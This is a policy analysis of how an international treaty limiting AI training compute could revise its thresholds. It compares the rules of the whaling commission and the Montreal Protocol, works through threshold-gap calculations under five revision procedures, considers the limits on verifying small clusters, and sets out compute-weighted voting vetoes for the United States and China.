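Letting the rule lapse when the parties cannot agree favours the state that least minds losing it. Romer and Rosenthal made a similar point about sunset laws, which end a public programme unless legislators renew it. They expected such laws to strengthen some agencies, because legislators would approve inflated budgets to save programmes they valued. States that feared having no AI treaty might likewise accept a very weak threshold. It makes little difference whether the threshold should fall or rise, since a state that wants no rule gains by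 refusing either way.

### No activity until states agree on a limit

In 1982 the whaling commission set the catch limits for commercial whaling at zero, starting with the 1985–86 seasons. It promised to assess the effects by 1990 and consider other limits. In 1994 it accepted a scientific method for calculating catches, but talks on how to inspect the hunts reached an impasse in 2007. Changing the limit required three quarters of the votes, so states opposed to whaling could keep it at zero by blocking any other number.

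They have done so for 40 years. Japan proposed catch limits for healthy whale populations in 2018 and lost the vote 41 to 27. In October 2026, Antigua and Barbuda and four other states sought a path back to commercial whaling, but Grenada withdrew their resolution on the last day of the meeting (Alberts, 2026, *International Whaling Commission rejects push to revive commercial whaling*).

But the main whaling states found ways around the ban. Norway had objected to it in 1982, so it was not bound and resumed commercial whaling in 1993. In the International Whaling Commission's *Resolution 1998-1* (1998), the other members complained that Norway had again raised its own quota. Iceland left the commission in 1992, rejoined in 2002 with a reservation against the ban, and resumed whaling in 2006. Japan left in 2019, the year after its defeat.

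WAMC's *Iceland may stop whaling* (2026) reports a Norwegian quota of 1,400 whales, a Japanese quota of up to 412, and 80 fin whales killed in Iceland that year. Whalers caught nearly 70,000 a year in the 1960s, so the ban has probably saved a great many whales even without these three states. But demand has also collapsed, with Japan's consumption of whale meat falling from about 200,000 tons a year in the 1960s to about 5,000. Demand for AI is growing, so states would be under far more pressure to leave a treaty that stopped AI training.

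A zero default can also give states leverage on unrelated matters. Indigenous communities hunt some whales for food under separate quotas, which used to expire unless the commission renewed them. In 2002 the quota for bowhead whales, which Alaskan and Russian communities hunt, failed with 32 votes for and 11 against, just short of the required majority. The commission's scientists had agreed that the population could sustain the hunt. According to the International Whaling Commission's *2002 Special Meeting* (2002), some opponents said that Japan's coastal villages should get a quota too.

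Alaskan whalers spent months unsure whether they could hunt legally, according to Alaska Public Media's *Reactions from Utqiagvik on a whaling quota rule change* (2018). The commission approved the bowhead quota by consensus that October, and a resolution to advance Japan's request failed at the same meeting. The earlier refusal to approve the quota had hurt the Alaskans without securing whales for Japan.

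If AI training had to stop whenever the parties failed to agree on a threshold, states with no large developers would gain the most by refusing to agree. They would lose little during a halt and could demand money or chips for their votes. They could do this whether the threshold needed to fall or rise, though developers waiting for an increase might pay more.

### An expert body's provisional number

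In 2018, the International Whaling Commission voted 58 to 7 to change the default for subsistence hunts. Under its *Amendments To The Schedule To The International Convention*, existing limits continue for another six years if the Scientific Committee advises that they will not harm the whale population, no country that relies on the hunt has requested a change based on need, and the commission finds that the hunt is continuing as before. The commission first used this procedure in September 2024, when it agreed by consensus to extend the limits unchanged, according to NOAA Fisheries' *United States Sees Progress at International Whaling Commission Meeting* (2024).

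This rule comes close to letting experts set the default, but the whaling scientists can only support the existing number. A compute treaty could let its technical body set a new threshold for a fixed period, as MIRI's thirty-day emergency rule does. Which parties gain by refusing to agree would then depend on what happens when that period ends.

If the old threshold returns when the experts' provisional one expires, a state that prefers the old one only has to wait. If the provisional threshold instead stays until the parties replace it, refusing to agree favours the states whose preferences are closest to the experts' number, which would give governments more reason to pressure the experts. A provisional period of about a year would at least give the conference time to meet and vote before the provisional threshold expired.

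When a threshold triggers a ban, raising it provisionally is riskier than lowering it provisionally. A developer could train a previously illegal model while the increase was in force and keep it after the old threshold returned. The technical body should therefore be able to lower a ban threshold provisionally but not raise it. A mistaken increase in a reporting threshold would do less harm, because developers could report their models once the old threshold returned.

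### Whether a ban should tighten automatically

If the treaty bans a fixed level of capability, a scheduled cut to the compute threshold seems the best of these defaults, because it prevents a state from weakening the limit by blocking agreement, and it does not stop all training. The argument for it depends on four premises.

The most secure assumption is that the compute needed to reach a given capability will keep falling. Almost all the evidence supports this, although estimates of how fast it will fall vary widely, and a ban might itself slow progress. A timetable could therefore lower the threshold by a modest factor, such as 2 or 3 a year, and leave larger cuts to a vote.

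Automatic cuts also assume that a threshold that is too high does more harm than one that is too low. This is reasonable if a model slightly above the correct threshold could be catastrophic, since a developer can resume a postponed project, but a trained model may already have been copied. Someone who thinks such models are still far off would see the cuts mainly as a loss of useful research. The assumption is much weaker for a reporting threshold.

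A third premise is that the parties would act too late without an automatic cut. The record is mixed. The Montreal Protocol's parties adjusted their limits seven times, but they had substitutes for the chemicals, and industry had reasons to cooperate. A training ban would probably face more resistance, because states with leading developers would benefit from every year of delay.

The weakest premise is that the parties would correct a cut that went too far. In the three-state example, if all must agree to raise the threshold, the strict state can veto a return to 10^24 after two automatic cuts have lowered it to 10^23. Whalers see the same problem in the whaling ban, because scientific agreement on how to calculate catches did not lead to any commercial quotas. A treaty with automatic cuts therefore needs a workable way to reverse them.

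### Persuading states to join and stay

Even if all four premises hold, states may refuse to join a treaty that tightens without their agreement, or leave once its limits begin to constrain them. This is probably the most serious objection to automatic cuts, and the whaling states' behaviour supports it. Departures would also do more damage to a compute treaty than to a whaling treaty. The commission can protect most whales while Norway hunts a few hundred, but one dangerous model trained outside a compute ban could defeat the ban's purpose. Parallel national controls could not prevent such training if the departing state already had enough chips.

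Drafters could reassure states by limiting the automatic cuts with a floor like the one suggested for an efficiency index. The treaty could also allow only a fixed number of cuts. Three cuts by a factor of 3 would lower the threshold from 10^24 to 3.7 × 10^22 FLOP, and the parties would then have to agree on a new timetable. After the last cut, however, the existing threshold would again stay in force by default, and states with large developers could gain by refusing to agree on a new timetable.

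A suspension vote would let the parties postpone a cut for a year if the evidence changed or the economic cost was too high. If the timetable matched a g of 3, one suspension would leave the threshold three times too high, and two in a row would leave it nine times too high. The first suspension might need only a simple majority, while another the following year might need two thirds.

A long notice period for withdrawal would discourage states from leaving to avoid the next cut. *Article XV* of MIRI's September draft (If Anyone Builds It) requires 12 months' notice and lets a state leave only if it decides that extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests. With yearly cuts, 12 months' notice would bind a departing state to one more cut, and 24 months' to two. The other parties would also have time to negotiate or restrict chip exports.

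States are less willing to join a treaty that is hard to leave. MIRI's draft would go further than most, since a state that left would still be subject to the treaty's protective measures if credible evidence showed that it was trying to build superintelligence. A floor on the compute threshold and a suspension vote seem more likely to win over a hesitant parliament, because they limit the obligation itself. A long notice period for withdrawal is still worth having, but a state determined to leave may ignore it.

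### A higher majority for loosening

The 1987 Montreal Protocol required more support to cancel its scheduled cut than to adopt a new one. A compute treaty could apply the same principle to every change in a ban threshold. For example, if 100 parties voted, 51 could lower the threshold but 67 would have to agree to raise it. This would make it harder for short-term commercial pressure to weaken the ban.

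The disadvantage is that a narrow majority could make a mistake that a larger one could not reverse. Suppose 51 parties vote to cut the threshold from 10^24 to 1.7 × 10^23 FLOP because they believe g is 6. A year later, better evidence shows that g was 3 over that period, so the new threshold should have been twice as high. Even if 15 of the 51 change their minds and join the 49 that opposed the cut, only 64 parties support a correction, which is too few to pass it.

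The treaty could make an exception for measurement errors. If the technical body revised its estimate of g, a simple majority could raise the threshold to the level the new estimate implied, and any further increase would need two thirds. The 64 parties could then correct the mistake but could not return the threshold to 10^24. The same majorities should apply to changes in the counting rules, because such changes can also loosen the ban.

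Requiring a high majority for all changes has less predictable effects. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin reports that Japan's 2018 proposal would also have let a simple majority amend the whaling Schedule, and that India suggested two thirds as a compromise. Under a simple majority rule, the South Atlantic sanctuary, which Japan opposed, would have passed at the same meeting.

Requiring a larger majority to raise the threshold than to lower it always favours the stricter side. States with large AI industries would notice this before joining and would probably ask for a floor or a suspension vote in return. Equal majorities make more sense for a reporting threshold that should rise with the frontier. If every increase needed a two-thirds vote, a minority could keep the old threshold in place while a growing number of unremarkable models crossed it.

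## One threshold under five revision procedures

Every revision procedure involves some delay, so a ban threshold is out of date part of the time even when the parties agree on every change. A simple calculation illustrates how large the error becomes under five procedures. It uses simplified assumptions and does not come from any of the draft treaties.

The ban starts at 10^24 FLOP, and its purpose is to hold capability constant. The threshold therefore has to fall each year by g, the yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency. The calculation uses g = 3 and g = 6, two of the central estimates discussed earlier, and measures the error as a gap:

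gap = threshold in force / threshold needed

A gap of 1 means the threshold is correct. A gap of 10 means developers can legally use ten times the compute they need to reach the forbidden level of capability.

### The size of the gap

The threshold is correct on the day the treaty takes effect, g never changes, and no state blocks a revision. Whoever sets a new threshold chooses the number that is correct on that day and makes no allowance for the delay. The procedures work as follows:

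- Ratified amendment: each amendment takes 2.2 years from adoption to entry into force, as the Kigali Amendment did. The parties adopt the next one on the day it enters into force.
- Yearly adjustment: a state makes a proposal every year, and it takes effect a year later.
- Yearly index: a technical body measures efficiency once a year, and the new threshold applies six months later.
- Timetable: the treaty divides the threshold by 3 on each anniversary, whatever g turns out to be. The table shows the fifth cut.
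- Provisional cut: after one year a technical body sets the correct threshold at once, but the parties do not confirm it, and it lapses after thirty days.

| Procedure | g = 3, when the change takes effect | g = 3, just before the next change | g = 6, when the change takes effect | g = 6, just before the next change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ratified amendment | 11 | 126 | 52 | 2,650 |
| Yearly adjustment | 3 | 9 | 6 | 36 |
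| Yearly index | 1.7 | 5.2 | 2.4 | 14.7 |
| Timetable, fifth cut | 1 | 3 | 32 | 192 |
| Provisional cut | 1 | 3.3 once it lapses | 1 | 7.0 once it lapses |

For the amendment, the adjustment and the index, the gap depends only on the delay before a change takes effect (d years) and the time between changes (i years). The gap is g^d when a change takes effect and grows to g^(d+i) just before the next one. Tacit acceptance follows the same formula, so a yearly change with a six-month objection period would produce the same gaps as the index.

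The figures for the ratified amendment understate the gap because they leave out the negotiations before adoption, which took seven years for the Kigali Amendment. Each year of negotiation over a fixed threshold would multiply the gap by another factor of 3 or 6.

The parties could reduce the gap by choosing each threshold for the day it takes effect. If they assumed that g would be 3 during an adjustment's one-year delay, and were right, the gap would range from 1 to 3. If g were 6 instead, the gap would range from 2 to 12, a third of the gap in the table. The forecasting error would not accumulate, because each proposal would start from a new measurement.

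The thirty-day provisional cut is accurate but brief. If the technical body used it once a year and the parties never confirmed it, the original threshold would apply for the other eleven months. After five years the gap would be 243 at g = 3 and 7,776 at g = 6. If the provisional cut lasted a full year, the body could replace it before it lapsed, and the gap would never exceed 3 or 6, respectively.

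### What a gap means for capability

Capability rises much more slowly than compute, so an 11-fold gap in compute produces a much smaller gap in capability. In the model that Ho and colleagues fitted to benchmark scores, multiplying training compute by some factor adds 0.168 times the natural logarithm of that factor to a model's capability score. The best models have improved by about 0.55 points a year on the same scale, and GPT-5 scores 1.05 points higher than the original GPT-4.

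On these figures, a gap of 11 lets developers exceed the forbidden level by 0.41 points, or about nine months of recent progress at the frontier. A gap of 52 corresponds to about 14 months. The gap of 2,650 just before a second ratified amendment takes effect corresponds to 1.3 points, more than the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5. The conversion is rough because it depends on the same three families of Llama models that made the estimate of g uncertain.

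Whether nine months of progress matters depends on how close the original threshold was to a dangerous level. If the drafters left a wide safety margin, yearly adjustments might be fast enough. MIRI calls its threshold of 10^24 FLOP a gamble, so MIRI presumably could not count on such a margin.

### How long a wrong timetable can run

The timetable works best if the drafters guess g correctly and gets steadily worse if they don't. If they assume 3 and the real figure is 6, the gap doubles with every cut, from 2 after the first to 32 after the fifth. The yearly adjustment has a gap of 6 on the day each change takes effect, so the timetable is more accurate only for the first two cuts.

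That suggests a review after two years. Suppose the review finds that g is 6, an extra fourfold cut takes effect six months later, and the treaty divides the threshold by 6 each year from then on. The gap peaks at 12 just before the second cut, and from the third year it stays between 1 and 6. The timetable could also cut the threshold monthly, since nobody has to meet to approve each cut, and this would keep the largest gap to about 6. At g = 3, each monthly cut would be just under 9%.

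A timetable can also lower the threshold too fast. If g is only 1.57, the lowest of the central estimates, dividing the threshold by three each year makes it about 25 times too low after five years. It would prohibit much harmless training.

The parties might not have to wait two years to notice a change. In tests on simulated data, Ho and colleagues' method usually detected a sudden doubling in the speed of AI progress within two or three months. But it also raised a false alarm 38% of the time on average when no change had occurred. Because of these false alarms, the method would be a reasonable trigger for an early review but a poor one for an automatic cut.

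### When the threshold becomes too low to verify

A threshold lowered to keep pace with algorithmic progress soon reaches a level that inspectors can't enforce. Starting from 10^24 FLOP, it falls to 10^22 after 4.2 years at g = 3 and after 2.6 years at g = 6. Sixteen H100 chips, the largest cluster that MIRI's drafts leave unmonitored, can perform 10^22 FLOP in about a week, according to Scher and colleagues' 8-bit estimate. The same run takes about 18 days if the chips achieve 40% of the 16-bit speed given in If Anyone Builds It's *Article II*.

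Verification gets difficult well before then, because a developer who wants to break the ban can wait longer than a week. The next table shows when a cluster of each size could first reach the forbidden level of capability, assuming a secret 90-day run on chips that each perform 10^15 FLOP per second.

| Size of the hidden cluster | g = 3 | g = 6 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 chips | 3 months | 2 months |
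| 16 chips | 1.9 years | 1.2 years |
| 1 chip | 4.4 years | 2.7 years |

Finding a cluster of 16 chips would be very hard. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* puts the world's AI computing capacity at 17.1 million H100-equivalents, so 16 H100s would be about a millionth of the total. Governments already struggle to track much larger quantities. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* gives a median estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents smuggled into China through 2025 despite American export controls, enough for about 41,000 clusters of this size.

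Ordinary computers become able to reach the threshold a little later. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) rates an H100 at three to ten times the capacity of most consumer hardware, so a single home computer would need roughly one to three years to perform 10^22 FLOP. After the threshold falls another tenfold, the same computer would need one to four months.

All five procedures have this problem because it comes from the algorithms, not the law. Small clusters can reach the forbidden capability legally if the parties leave the threshold at 10^24, and illegally, with little risk of detection, if the parties lower it on time. Lowering it is better, since large companies would probably still obey the law, but neither choice holds capability constant. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* draws the related conclusion that the amount of monitored compute has to grow over time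 or be large from the start.

A treaty that does not slow algorithmic research therefore delays dangerous models by a few years at most, and the length of the delay depends on how much compute such a model takes today. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of ways to verify and enforce AI agreements, lists one proposal that bans training above 10^25 FLOP and two that set the ban at 10^27. From 10^27, an updated threshold would take 10.5 years to fall to 10^22 at g = 3, or 6.4 years at g = 6. But drafters can't gain those extra years just by setting a higher threshold, because if a model trained with 10^24 FLOP is already dangerous, a threshold of 10^27 permits it from the first day.

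Slowing research has a much larger effect. If restrictions reduced g to 1.5, the threshold would take 11 years to fall from 10^24 to 10^22 FLOP, and at 1.2 it would take 25 years. A limit on compute might slow research somewhat on its own, but that effect is untested. States could secretly break direct restrictions on research, like those in MIRI's drafts. Even so, imperfect restrictions that cut g from 6 to 3 would give the parties another year and a half.

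### Replacing consumption with compute in the vote

The figures for a yearly adjustment assume that no state blocks it. Each year a state does block it, the gap grows by another factor of 3 or 6, so it matters which states could block a change alone. The Montreal Protocol had two voting rules, and both can be tried on AI with computing capacity in place of CFC consumption.

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz et al., 2025) found that in March 2025 the United States hosted about 75% of the world's AI supercomputer performance and China about 15%. The European Union's systems had about a seventeenth of the American capacity. Epoch AI estimated in October 2026, from customs records and production data, that 72% of the AI compute supplied since 2022 had ended up in the United States and about 10% in China.

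The 1987 rule required two thirds of the votes and half of total consumption. If Epoch AI's compute shares took the place of consumption, the United States could block any change alone, because all the other states together have only 28% of the compute. China could not, because the others would still have 90%. The United States could not force a change through alone, because it would need two thirds of the votes.

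More generally, if the supporters of a change must hold a share q of all compute, a state can block the change alone when its share is greater than 1 − q. Cancelling the Protocol's scheduled cut in CFCs required the support of parties with two thirds of consumption, so any state with more than a third could protect the cut. On Epoch AI's figures, again only the United States has more than a third of compute, so it could stop the parties from either speeding up a timetable or suspending it.

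If a compute treaty copied the 1990 rule, which requires separate majorities of developing countries and of other parties, neither the United States nor China could block a revision alone, because each would have one vote in a large group. A country's compute would affect the vote only if the treaty used compute to define the groups.

Suppose one group contains the states that host at least a tenth of the world's AI compute, and the other contains everyone else. The compute shares reported by Pilz and colleagues put the United States and China in the first group. A majority of a two-member group requires both members, so each has a veto. If a third state qualified, no single state could block, but any two could. If China's share fell below 10%, the United States would be alone in the group and have the only veto. *Chart of the Week*, an investment newsletter from Banyan Hill, puts China's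 share below 10%, based on its reading of Epoch AI's data.

### Disputed shares and changing vetoes

A Chinese source instead ranks China ahead of the United States. *Modeling AI-Driven Production and Competitiveness* (2025) cites a white paper by the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology that gives China 39% of the world's "intelligent computing capacity" and the United States 31%. The table shows which states could block a revision alone under each set of figures.

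| Voting rule | Epoch AI: US 72%, China 10% | Chinese academy: US 31%, China 39% |
|---|---|---|
| 1987 rule for an adjustment (half of compute) | United States | Neither |
| 1987 rule for cancelling a scheduled cut (two thirds of compute) | United States | China |
| 1990 rule with developing countries and others as the groups | Neither | Neither |
| 1990 rule with the US and China as one group | Either | Either |

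The American lead in Epoch AI's figures is more credible because a survey of individual computing sites and an analysis of trade records both show it. But both methods miss a lot. Pilz and colleagues estimate that they captured only 10 to 20% of all AI supercomputers, and warn that adding a single system can significantly change the distribution. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats its figures for Chinese clusters as lower bounds.

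ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* describes two separate estimates of China's total compute, based on the supply of chips and the needs of Chinese models. Both came to about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, a figure ChinaTalk considers reliable only to within a factor of ten. If China had six times as much compute as Epoch AI's 10% share implies, and the estimates for other countries were correct, the American share would fall to 48% and the veto would disappear. That is unlikely, but a treaty should not make a veto depend on such an uncertain estimate.

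The parties would also have to decide whether to count compute toward the state that hosts it or the state whose companies use it. According to iG's *Como empresas de IA da China contornam sanções para obter chips dos EUA* (2026), the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, expected about 24% of China's computing capacity to come from data centres abroad by the end of 2026. Three quarters of those sites are in Southeast Asia. Counting that capacity as China's would raise its share from 10% to about 13%, which would not change any of the results for the 1987 rule. Counting compute by owner would not help China either, since Epoch AI found that five American companies held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025.

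The unit of measurement also affects a state's weight. Banyan Hill reports that China received about 18% of AI chips by number, almost twice its share by performance. A state that wanted to give China more weight could propose counting chips instead of measuring their performance.

National shares of compute can also change quickly. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the computing power of newly sold chips has grown about 2.5× a year since 2024. At that rate, the latest year's chips make up about 60% of all capacity ever sold. A state with 10% of the existing total that bought 30% of the next year's chips would have 22% a year later. If the treaty updated the weights every year, states could gain votes by building data centres, even though the treaty is meant to limit AI training. Fixing the weights at the date of signature would remove that incentive, but the votes would soon stop matching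 the distribution of compute. A state would have to declare smuggled chips before they counted towards its votes, so it might forgo those votes to keep the chips.

A compute test can't easily give both the United States and China a veto. China holds 10% of all compute, so it could block a change alone only if approval required supporters to hold more than 90%. The remaining states, which together hold 18%, could then block changes too, and some fairly small coalitions among them might also be able to. If drafters want the two countries to have equal vetoes, it would be simpler to name them in the treaty, as MIRI's November draft does for its council.
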